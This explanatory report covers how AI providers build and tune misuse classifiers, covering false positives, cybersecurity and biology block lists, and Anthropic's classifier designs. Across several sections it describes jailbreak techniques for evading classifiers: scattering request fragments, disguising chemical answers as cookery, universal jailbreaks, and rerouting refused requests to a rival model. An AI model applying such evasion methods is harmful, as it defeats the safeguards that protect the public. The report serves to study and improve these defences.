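# Safeguards that block specific misuse techniques: false positives and the limits of targeted patching

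## What misuse classifiers are and the two ways they err

Companies that sell access to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, forbid certain uses of them, such as writing ransomware or planning a biological weapon. They enforce these rules partly with misuse classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that run beside the main model, read the requests or the answers, and decide whether the main model may respond. Each classifier covers a particular kind of misuse, so a provider may run several at once. Much of the public information about them comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so the company that builds the systems also supplies most of the measurements.

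### Where a classifier sits

A classifier can check the request, the answer, or the two together. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described an Anthropic system with an input classifier, which checked the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which checked the answer as the model produced it. At every token (a word or a piece of one), the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a set threshold. Users could therefore see a reply appear word by word, without waiting for a check on the finished text, but occasionally a reply stopped partway through.

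The drawback was that the output classifier did not receive the question, and some answers look harmless without it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of the request. Testers paid to attack both designs found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older pair and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was about half as high, but the comparison rests on small numbers, since the older rate would have produced only about four weaknesses in 226,000 attempts.

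A classifier can also use the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has cybersecurity safeguards that work this way. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), a probe reads the activations for all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. Their combined verdicts determine whether the conversation is blocked.

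### The other layers of defence

Providers also train the main model to decline harmful requests. This refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, whereas a classifier is a separate system that the provider can retrain without changing the model. Sharma and colleagues ran automated tests using jailbreak attempts that they had kept out of the classifiers' training. Adding classifiers raised the refusal rate from 14% for the model alone to over 95%.

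Access controls apply earlier and determine who may use a model or one of its abilities. They depend on facts about the customer, such as their employer or professional role, that can rarely be reliably determined from the text of a request.

Reviewing logs catches things a classifier cannot, but it happens too late to stop a user from reading an answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes individual conversations and then searches the summaries for patterns that no single exchange would show, such as an automated influence campaign. The company can respond by warning a customer or closing an account. With Fable 5, it began to require that even business customers' traffic be kept for 30 days, partly so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests.

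Sharma and colleagues compare these layered safeguards to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, an image from research on accidents. Every slice has holes, but the stack holds as long as the holes don't line up. They line up when the same trick in a prompt works against both the model's training and the classifier.

### False positives and false negatives

A classifier can go wrong by blocking a harmless request (a false positive) or by letting a harmful one through (a false negative). Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 requests arrive and 20 of them are harmful.

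| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 18 (correct blocks) | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Harmless requests | 49 (false positives) | 931 (correct passes) | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

This classifier blocks 49 of the 980 harmless requests, or 5%. But it blocks only 67 requests in total, so 73% of the requests it blocks are harmless. People often confuse these two percentages. A programmer can use the 5% to estimate how often the classifier will block harmless work. An investigator looking into a blocked user needs the 73%, and should conclude that the user was probably not attempting misuse. The gap between the two figures widens as harmful requests become rarer.

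Published figures often give neither quantity. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues reported that a later system flagged 0.05% of traffic. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. All of these are shares of total traffic, both harmful and harmless, and the matching figure in the table is 67 in 1,000, or 6.7%. When nearly all traffic is harmless, such a figure puts a rough ceiling on the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks, but it doesn't show how many of the blocked requests were harmless. The Fable 5 figure also counts sessions, which can each contain many requests, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

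A classifier can block a harmless request without the block counting as a false positive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a September update, defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. In July 2026, Anthropic listed penetration testing, the legitimate work of breaking into a company's network at its request to report the weak points, among the activities it expected to block for Fable 5 until it had better ways of limiting access to people it could trust. Under the September definition, blocking such a tester is not an error. A count of errors on that definition will therefore be lower than a count of harmless requests blocked, which is the number that matters to the people turned away.

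### Dual use, uplift and jailbreaks

The penetration tester's problem comes from dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or task can serve a legitimate end or a harmful one. A company may scan its own code for vulnerabilities to fix them, and a thief may scan the same code to break in. Anthropic said in July that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with whose permission. If both people type the same words, a classifier given only those words will classify them the same way and be wrong about one of them. Better training can reduce many kinds of error but can't fix this one, so the provider has to either learn more about the user or choose which mistake it prefers to make.

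That choice depends partly on uplift, meaning what a model adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond the tools they already have. A model that repeats a textbook gives little uplift, however alarming the subject. Sharma and colleagues, writing about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, argued that a non-expert gains significant uplift only if the model's answers are detailed and specific. The answers must also be reliably correct, because a non-expert cannot check them, and must help with the great majority of the separate questions that come up, because a weapon takes many steps and one missing step can stop the work.

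The last of those conditions explains why researchers sort jailbreaks by breadth. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should have stopped. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal one in effect removes the safeguards for a whole class of harmful behaviour. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks in an early version of their system, using ten forbidden questions. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, the testers extracted some harmful information, but nobody met the threshold for a universal jailbreak, which was a method that drew out answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

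Whether that is good enough depends on the kind of harm. The argument from many steps fits weapons production well but cybersecurity less well, because one working attack on widely used software can do serious damage by itself. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

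### A technique and a capability

A technique is one way of getting a result from a model, while a capability is the model's ability to produce that result at all. This difference is easy to overlook when a jailbreak is in the news.

Suppose a locksmith can open almost any front door, and a receptionist takes the calls and turns away anyone who sounds like a burglar. A burglar discovers that the receptionist will send the locksmith to any flat if the caller can read out the name on a letter addressed there. Reading out the name is a technique, and the locksmith's skill is the capability. When the firm learns of the trick, it tells the receptionist to stop accepting letters as proof. This blocks the trick, but it also leaves a few genuine tenants who have no other proof locked out overnight. The locksmith can still open the same doors, and a burglar may still get past the receptionist with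 a different story or call another locksmith.

A targeted patch is a new or retrained classifier meant to block one reported technique. Anthropic made such a patch for Fable 5 in June 2026, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports a success rate of over 99% against the technique it targeted.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Two of Anthropic's models illustrate the same distinction. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. The two models have the same weights and launched at the same price. Fable 5 came with additional classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model), and for work on building frontier AI systems. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers one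 of these classifiers goes to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice of the switch. Anthropic says that in sessions where no classifier triggers, Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5.

Cybersecurity results show how much the classifiers block. In ExploitBench, a model tries to build exploits, code that takes advantage of a software vulnerability, for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The test divides the work into 16 steps. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 completed an average of 10.75 steps, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. When Anthropic applied Fable 5's safeguards to the test, they flagged 407 of 410 runs. This took an average of 27 turns, which suggests that the model had often begun the task before it was blocked. Anthropic noted at launch that its cyber evaluations of Fable 5 involved no attempts to evade the safeguards, so results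 like this one describe how the classifiers handle people who don't try to hide what they are doing.

The weaker model that takes over still has some ability to develop exploits. In Anthropic's figures, Opus 4.8 got about a third of the way through ExploitBench. On a separate test involving the Firefox browser, it produced a full working exploit in 8.8% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. These results complicate the claim in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. A user whom the classifiers send to Opus 4.8 loses most of the newer model's extra ability but can still use what the older model could already do.

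Mythos 5 keeps some of Fable 5's safeguards, and which ones it keeps depends on the customer. The partners who defend software got it without the cybersecurity safeguards. For biologists, Anthropic planned a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Because the classifiers are separate from the model and from one another, the company can choose which domains' classifiers to remove for each customer.

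The November versions keep the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model, with Mythos open to organisations that apply through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also says the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards.

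Anthropic's assessment of theft, published with Fable 5, is the clearest evidence that classifiers don't remove a model's capabilities. Anthropic judged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without any safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were prioritizing this. Anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model without the classifiers, which run separately.

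## Deciding what to block when a request can serve attack or defence

A rule against "misuse" is too vague to train a classifier on. The provider has to turn it into a list of tasks and decide whether the model should help a stranger with each one. Because so much work in cybersecurity and biology is dual use, any list will block some legitimate users or let some attackers get help, and usually both.

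### Four categories of cybersecurity work

In July 2026, Anthropic published its list for Fable 5, which sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system; hijacking internet traffic | Block everything |
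| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; breaking out of a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing patches; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow |

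The categories depend on how useful a task is to attackers compared with defenders. Ransomware is very useful to an extortionist and almost useless to a hospital's security team, so it falls under prohibited use. Installing a patch helps only the defender. A working exploit is useful to both, because a tester may need one to prove to a client that a flaw is serious.

Anthropic doesn't apply this test strictly. It prohibits some techniques that it concedes defenders regularly use, such as evading antivirus software or copying data out of a network, because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. Its help page for its other models, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, defines prohibited activities more narrowly, as ones that people almost always use maliciously and that have little or no legitimate defensive application. Some items on the Fable 5 list would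 not meet that definition.

Fable 5 blocks all high-risk dual-use requests, because a classifier can rarely tell who is asking or whether they have permission. For customers Anthropic has vetted, its *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes a tier in which approved organisations may develop exploits and other offensive tools. Activities forbidden in every tier include mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent. Most of these are harmful results or motives. When Anthropic knows who is asking, it can forbid these and still allow the tools, which it has to block for anonymous users.

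Small differences in wording can change a request from prohibited to benign. Debugging malware is a prohibited use, for example, while reverse-engineering it is benign. An email that tricks someone into installing malware is prohibited, but the cybersecurity classifiers don't cover a scam email with no malware. Anthropic leaves some related topics to separate classifiers and doesn't consider others harmful.

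The low-risk label could easily mislead a user, because it describes how dangerous a task is and is a poor guide to whether Fable 5 will help with it. Anthropic says it isn't highly concerned about these tasks, yet it blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin, deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones.

### The high-uplift rule

Vulnerability finding falls into either dual-use category, depending on what other tools can find. Anthropic aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, which it calls high-uplift vulnerability finding. By this it meant very complex flaws that typically only top security experts can identify. If many available models can already find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it does little to keep the flaw from attackers and deprives defenders of a chance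 to fix it.

This rule rests on the security community's long-held view, shared by the US government, that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and report them responsibly. Attackers also gain, because they can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or by studying a patch. Anthropic compromised by blocking the automatic writing of exploits and the search for exceptional vulnerabilities, while allowing the search for ordinary ones.

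The line between what to block and what to allow moves as other models improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have given an attacker a great advantage. The same capability gives no advantage today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

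The rule makes sense as a description of which outputs are dangerous, but it is hard to see how a classifier could apply it accurately. A request to check a file for security problems reads the same whether the file contains a crude mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for years, and often the user doesn't know which it is. Even after the model has answered, applying the rule would require knowing what every other widely available model would have found in the same file. The classifier would probably have to rely on rougher signs, such as the kind of software involved, and those signs would sometimes be wrong.

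The rule also withholds from ordinary defenders the findings they cannot get elsewhere. What it blocks depends on other companies too, because Anthropic's reason for blocking those searches disappears once a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even if that release was unwise.

### What Fable 5.1 changed

In September, Anthropic changed this part of the boundary. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new model may search for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Requests for exploits or penetration testing still go to one of the company's Opus models, as do requests to scan binaries for vulnerabilities. A binary is the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, as opposed to the source code that programmers write.

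Anthropic explains that searching binaries is more commonly an offensive technique because defenders usually have the source code of the software they maintain, while attackers often don't. This distinction is easier for the classifier to apply than the high-uplift rule, because the request shows the form of the software but not the abilities of rival models.

Access to source code is still only a rough guide to intent. Anyone can download the source of an open-source project, including someone who plans to attack the companies that use it. A hospital may have good reason to check the software in its medical equipment even if the manufacturer won't share the source. Anthropic accepts that people sometimes have innocent reasons to search a binary, but blocks the request anyway. The classifier also can't block all work on binaries, because malware usually reaches its victims as a compiled program.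 It has to distinguish an analyst studying a malicious binary, which is benign use, from someone looking for weaknesses in an ordinary one.

Test results that Anthropic published with the model suggest why it made sense to allow one task and block the other. In the OSS-Fuzz evaluation, a model looks for a flaw in fully patched open-source software and then tries to develop it into an exploit. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1, made at least some progress in 78.7% of trials with its safeguards off. Opus 5, which was already public and allowed to search source code, did so in 79.4%. The models differed much more in what they could do with a flaw. Mythos 5.1 earned the top score, for taking control of what the program does next, 17 times, compared with 4 times for Opus 5.

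On these figures, a ban on searching source code would have kept little from an attacker who could use Opus 5 instead, while a ban on exploits withheld a real advantage. However, the comparison measures only how often each model found a flaw. It doesn't show whether the newer model found subtler flaws, the kind the high-uplift rule was meant to cover.

Anthropic attributes part of Fable 5.1's reduction in false positives to the new permission to look for vulnerabilities. A provider can block fewer legitimate users by building a more accurate classifier or by deciding to allow more kinds of request, and a single figure for the improvement can combine the two.

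### The Wassenaar precedent

Governments have had the same difficulty in writing rules about hacking tools. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added controls on "intrusion software". Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating those controls. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she recalls that the wording was so broad that it inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure, incident response and coordinated defence. Someone reporting a flaw to a foreign company may need to send code that demonstrates it, and waiting for an export licence would leave the flaw open. The negotiators eventually won exemptions for defensive activity.

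Moussouris raised this history to oppose the export controls that the US Secretary of Commerce had imposed on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to suspend access to both models. She argued that defenders need to be able to ask an AI model to fix the bugs in a file, explain why each fix matters and write tests to confirm that it works. Such tests are a problem for any rule that allows fixes and forbids exploits, because a test of a security fix often works by trying to trigger the original flaw, which is also how an exploit begins. A rule that describes only what the code does is likely to block both.

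She is a participant with a strong view about the Fable 5 controls, but the precedent is directly relevant to Anthropic's categories. Both Anthropic and the Wassenaar states described a type of tool because they could not describe the intentions of the person using it. The main difference is how quickly they can correct a mistake. Anthropic published its list in July and relaxed it in September, whereas the Wassenaar exemptions took years. A company can also tighten its list just as quickly, without negotiating with anyone.

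### Biology

The comparison between attackers and defenders is less useful in biology, because a beneficial project and a dangerous one can require the same step. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with either step is not enough to determine what the scientist plans to do next. Anthropic adds that sophisticated actors know this and present dangerous work as ordinary research.

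Before Fable 5, Anthropic's models blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because it had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

Anthropic's main example was a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos 5 had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic hadn't trained it for this task, but it outperformed specialised protein models. The skill is useful for gene therapy, but Anthropic warned that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The company also noted that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. The result is therefore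 good evidence that the model had become useful to biologists, but much weaker evidence about how much it could help someone make a weapon.

Anthropic chose to block far more than it thought was dangerous. Fable 5 launched in June with almost all biology questions going to a weaker model, including ones about a patient's lab results or a student's coursework. The company says it would otherwise have delayed the release by weeks or months to refine the classifier. Releasing the model sooner let people in other fields use it immediately, but those with biology questions were mostly left with the weaker model.

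In August, a retrained classifier began allowing most everyday health and educational questions, and more of the clinical questions healthcare professionals ask. It still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Fable 5.1 kept that restriction in September. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic therefore draws the boundary differently in biology than in cybersecurity. It classes a professional's work patching servers or investigating a break-in as benign. In biology, a member of the public can now get an answer about symptoms, while a researcher's questions about designing a drug are sent to a weaker model. Anthropic believes Fable 5's extra ability could do the most good, and also the most harm, on the researcher's questions.

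### Two grant applications

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case that was hard to judge. In May, before Fable 5 existed, a classifier blocked a request for help writing a grant application. The proposed research would have altered how the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spreads and evades the immune system, and would have selected for more harmful versions in live animals. Chikungunya causes severe pain and fever that can last for weeks or months, and it has no licensed treatment. Anthropic accepted that similar research could lead to better vaccines and treatments, but it could also make the virus more dangerous.

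Anthropic became more suspicious because the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. It investigated and found that the request was connected to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where it doesn't offer its models. The platform's developer had built a way to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days, and Claude later gave editorial help with written work from the same research. Anthropic withheld the institutions' names and did not claim that the scientists intended harm.

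By contrast, the classifiers allowed another application in the same report because it was dual-use and explicitly focused on weakening a virus. It proposed to identify genes that orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox, use to disable an immune defence. The researchers planned to confirm that removing one of these genes made the virus weaker in mice. Anthropic judged that the knowledge would be equally useful for weakening a virus and for preserving or strengthening it. Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design.

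Both projects studied how a virus evades the immune system, but the stated aim of one was to make the virus more harmful and of the other to make it less harmful. A classifier can reasonably look for this difference, but it would be relying on the applicant's own description of the work.

Asking people more directly about their motives might not help much, because they may not know the purpose of the programme they work for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. The company concludes that in highly technical dual-use areas, no classifier can allow the benefits while preventing the harm, and that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

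Under such programmes, a company still decides whose research deserves help. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story about the report, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called this an uncomfortable position for AI companies. He said it has them making "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight."

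### Where OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI looks first at the user's intent and authorization. Its Cyber Abuse Policy, set out in the documentation for its Daybreak security products, forbids compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. It also forbids dual-use work by anyone who has malicious intent, lacks authorization or exceeds it. Under this wording, whether a penetration test is acceptable or abusive depends on whether the system's owner has agreed to it.

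Because an automated monitor can't check for the owner's agreement, OpenAI also has to classify requests by task. It prohibits data exfiltration, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorized testing. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* lists penetration testing, vulnerability research and malware analysis among dual-use tasks. The two companies' lists agree on most of the obvious cases but differ on malware analysis, since Anthropic's July list classes reverse engineering malware as benign.

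The difference may matter less in practice than on paper. OpenAI offers fewer refusals for malware analysis and incident response through Daybreak Blue, the lower of its two levels of approved access. By October, Anthropic listed both activities under the lowest tier of its own verification programme, which promises fewer interruptions. Evidently, the classifiers had been interfering with these tasks even though they were classed as benign.

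OpenAI also applies stricter safeguards to stronger models, even when the customer and task can be the same. A customer approved for Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra applies its standard safeguards unless the customer's organisation also has the higher level, Daybreak Red. Anthropic similarly allows some requests on Opus that it blocks on Fable.

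For biology, OpenAI tells developers that it sorts requests into risk thresholds and may restrict or block users over suspicious biological or chemical activity. It also offers a special access programme for beneficial work in the life sciences. Its guidance gives more detail about the penalties than about the subjects that trigger them. A virologist could learn from Anthropic's August announcement that Fable 5 would send a professional question to a weaker model, but could not tell from OpenAI's guidance whether the same question would cross a threshold.

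## Building a classifier that is accurate and cheap enough to run

Once a provider has decided which tasks to block, it needs a classifier that can apply that decision to every request in a fraction of a second. The classifier has to be cheap to run and has to work even when users try to trick it. Anthropic has published in some detail how it builds its own, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The method starts from a constitution, a set of written rules on which content is allowed and which is blocked.

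### From written rules to a trained classifier

Sharma and colleagues published the constitution they used for chemical weapons. Its harmful section covers topics such as obtaining restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless section is much longer. It covers common medicines, cleaning products and school chemistry, as well as topics that share vocabulary with the harmful ones, such as purifying natural gas, scaling up agriculture and accessing a college laboratory. These are presumably included so that the classifier won't flag text just because it contains a word like "purify". The researchers found that spelling out what is allowed was essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

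A "helpful-only" language model, which Anthropic has not trained to refuse, then writes the training examples. An ordinary model would decline to write the harmful ones. The helpful-only model writes requests on every topic in the constitution, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each request. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers multiply the examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add ordinary harmless requests that contractors collected.

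The classifier is itself a language model, which the researchers fine-tune (train further for one task) on these examples. The output classifier is awkward to train because it has to judge unfinished answers. At every token, it must predict the label given to the whole answer. Early in training, each prediction counts separately. Later, the researchers gradually switch to counting the highest prediction so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, where one high score permanently stops the answer.

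The next step is red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the system to find its weaknesses. The researchers then revise the rules and examples and train again. The first prototype needed another round because, although no tester found a universal jailbreak for it, it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, the researchers lengthened the harmless half of the constitution, added more kinds of rewriting, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model.

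Red-teaming can also expose faults outside the classifier. A software bug in the prototype let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. As a result, one tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak.

### What the first version achieved

In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the improved classifiers cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

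The refusal figure is uncertain. It represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's February 2025 post on the work acknowledged that the increase was not statistically significant. It also applies only to chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's broader constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they measured a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, so covering more subjects seems to have led to more than four times as many refusals.

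Anthropic then invited the public to attack the chemical-weapons version for a week. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions together spent roughly 3,700 hours on the contest. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough to count, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

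### Reading the request and the answer together

The first version checked inputs and outputs separately, and attackers learned to exploit the gap between the two checks. Cunningham and colleagues describe two families of attack. In one, the attacker scatters fragments of a harmful request through a longer text, so the input classifier does not detect it. In the other, the model disguises its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the text looks like cookery to the output classifier.

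The exchange classifier closes much of this gap. It can detect that the user set up a code, and it checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes, so it often catches the scattered fragments when the model begins to reassemble them. The researchers built it by extending their existing input classifier to cover the answer as well, which required no new training method.

Disguises like these usually make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but it scored 49% and 32.3% under two of these attacks. An attacker may therefore get a worse answer than an honest user, but the difference between the two attacks' scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

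The exchange classifier also made universal jailbreaks, the most serious attacks, harder to find. Four of the 13 serious weaknesses that testers found in the older pair were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each to develop. Testers found one universal jailbreak in the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. But the exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the older pair, because a larger model now read every answer.

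### Checking in two stages

Most traffic is plainly harmless and doesn't need a careful check. A cascade saves money by running a cheap classifier on every exchange and passing only the suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. The cheap classifier can't block anything by itself, so it can raise many false alarms without users noticing. Its misses matter more, because the second classifier never checks an exchange that the first one lets through. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their red-teaming examples.

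In the first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run as the expensive one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the expensive classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The cheap classifier accounts for 77% of that, so any further large saving had to come from the cheap classifier.

OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for biology. The first stage has the easier task of detecting whether content concerns biology, and a more compute-intensive classifier then examines the exchanges that do.

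### Linear probes

Anthropic made its first stage nearly free by reusing the main model's activations, which the model computes anyway and normally discards after use. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. At each token, it computes

p = σ(w · a + b)

where *a* is the list of activations at that token, *w* is a list of weights learned in training, and *b* is a learned constant. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The total inside the brackets, before the conversion, is the logit. A positive logit means that the probe considers the exchange more likely harmful than harmless.

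Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma models to illustrate how much computation a probe saves. A probe reading every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

So simple a formula makes mistakes, and the researchers changed the training in two ways to reduce them. They averaged the logit over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word couldn't set off the probe. They also changed how much each token counts. Suppose that two conversations open with the same harmless sentences and only one later turns harmful. The training labels describe whole conversations, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening. Instead, the researchers gave each token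 the weight

weight of token t = e^(z_t/τ) ÷ (the sum of e^(z/τ) over all tokens)

where *z_t* is the averaged logit at that token and *τ* controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens that the probe considers harmless then count for almost nothing, and it pays no real penalty for calling a harmless opening harmless. A confident alarm in a conversation that stays harmless counts heavily, as it should, since in use it would interrupt a legitimate user.

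On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the resulting probe stopped more attacks than the cascade's low-compute classifier and nearly as many as the high-compute one. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason to let it escalate exchanges but not block them on its own.

### Combining the two scores

When the probe does escalate an exchange, Anthropic's production system keeps the probe's score and mixes it with the second classifier's:

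final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 2, meaning an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier gives −3, or about 5%. The final logit is (0.55 × 2) − (0.45 × 3) = −0.25, or about 44%. If the provider blocks only exchanges with a positive final logit, this one goes through. The classifier's score outweighs the probe's here, but a higher probe logit could have made the final logit positive.

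Combining the probe with a separate classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and one classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than two classifiers combined. The researchers chose how to weight the scores using the same data they used for the comparison, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but a plain average did nearly as well.

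According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's answers more easily than its internal activations. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but its techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the defence.

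The Google researchers also found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, where averaging over thousands of harmless lines can hide a few harmful ones. One remedy was to use the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. Google deployed its probes with Gemini, and the researchers also tested a cascade that works differently from Anthropic's. The probe's score settles a case when it is very high or very low, and a general language model classifies the cases in between. The cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

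### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared their four designs on computing cost, weaknesses and refusals. The cost column sets the older pair of classifiers at 100.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
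| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The compute saving in the last row can be worked out from the row above it. The cascade's compute total was 27.8, of which the first stage used 77%, or 21.4. The second stage used the other 6.4 to read about 10% of traffic, so reading all of it would have taken about 64. In the final system, the probe uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and 5.5% of 64 is 3.5. The total now depends almost entirely on how often the probe escalates, and would roughly double if it escalated twice as many exchanges. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

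Of every 100,000 queries, the probe escalates about 5,500 and the system refuses about 50. Anthropic describes this 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper counts all refused queries, including harmful ones. Anthropic also calls it an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%, but that figure came from a different sample and counted conversations rather than queries. In the table, Anthropic's own later build of the older design refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two-stage cascade, so its clear advantage over the cascade is that it is cheaper to run.

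### What 1,700 hours of red-teaming can show

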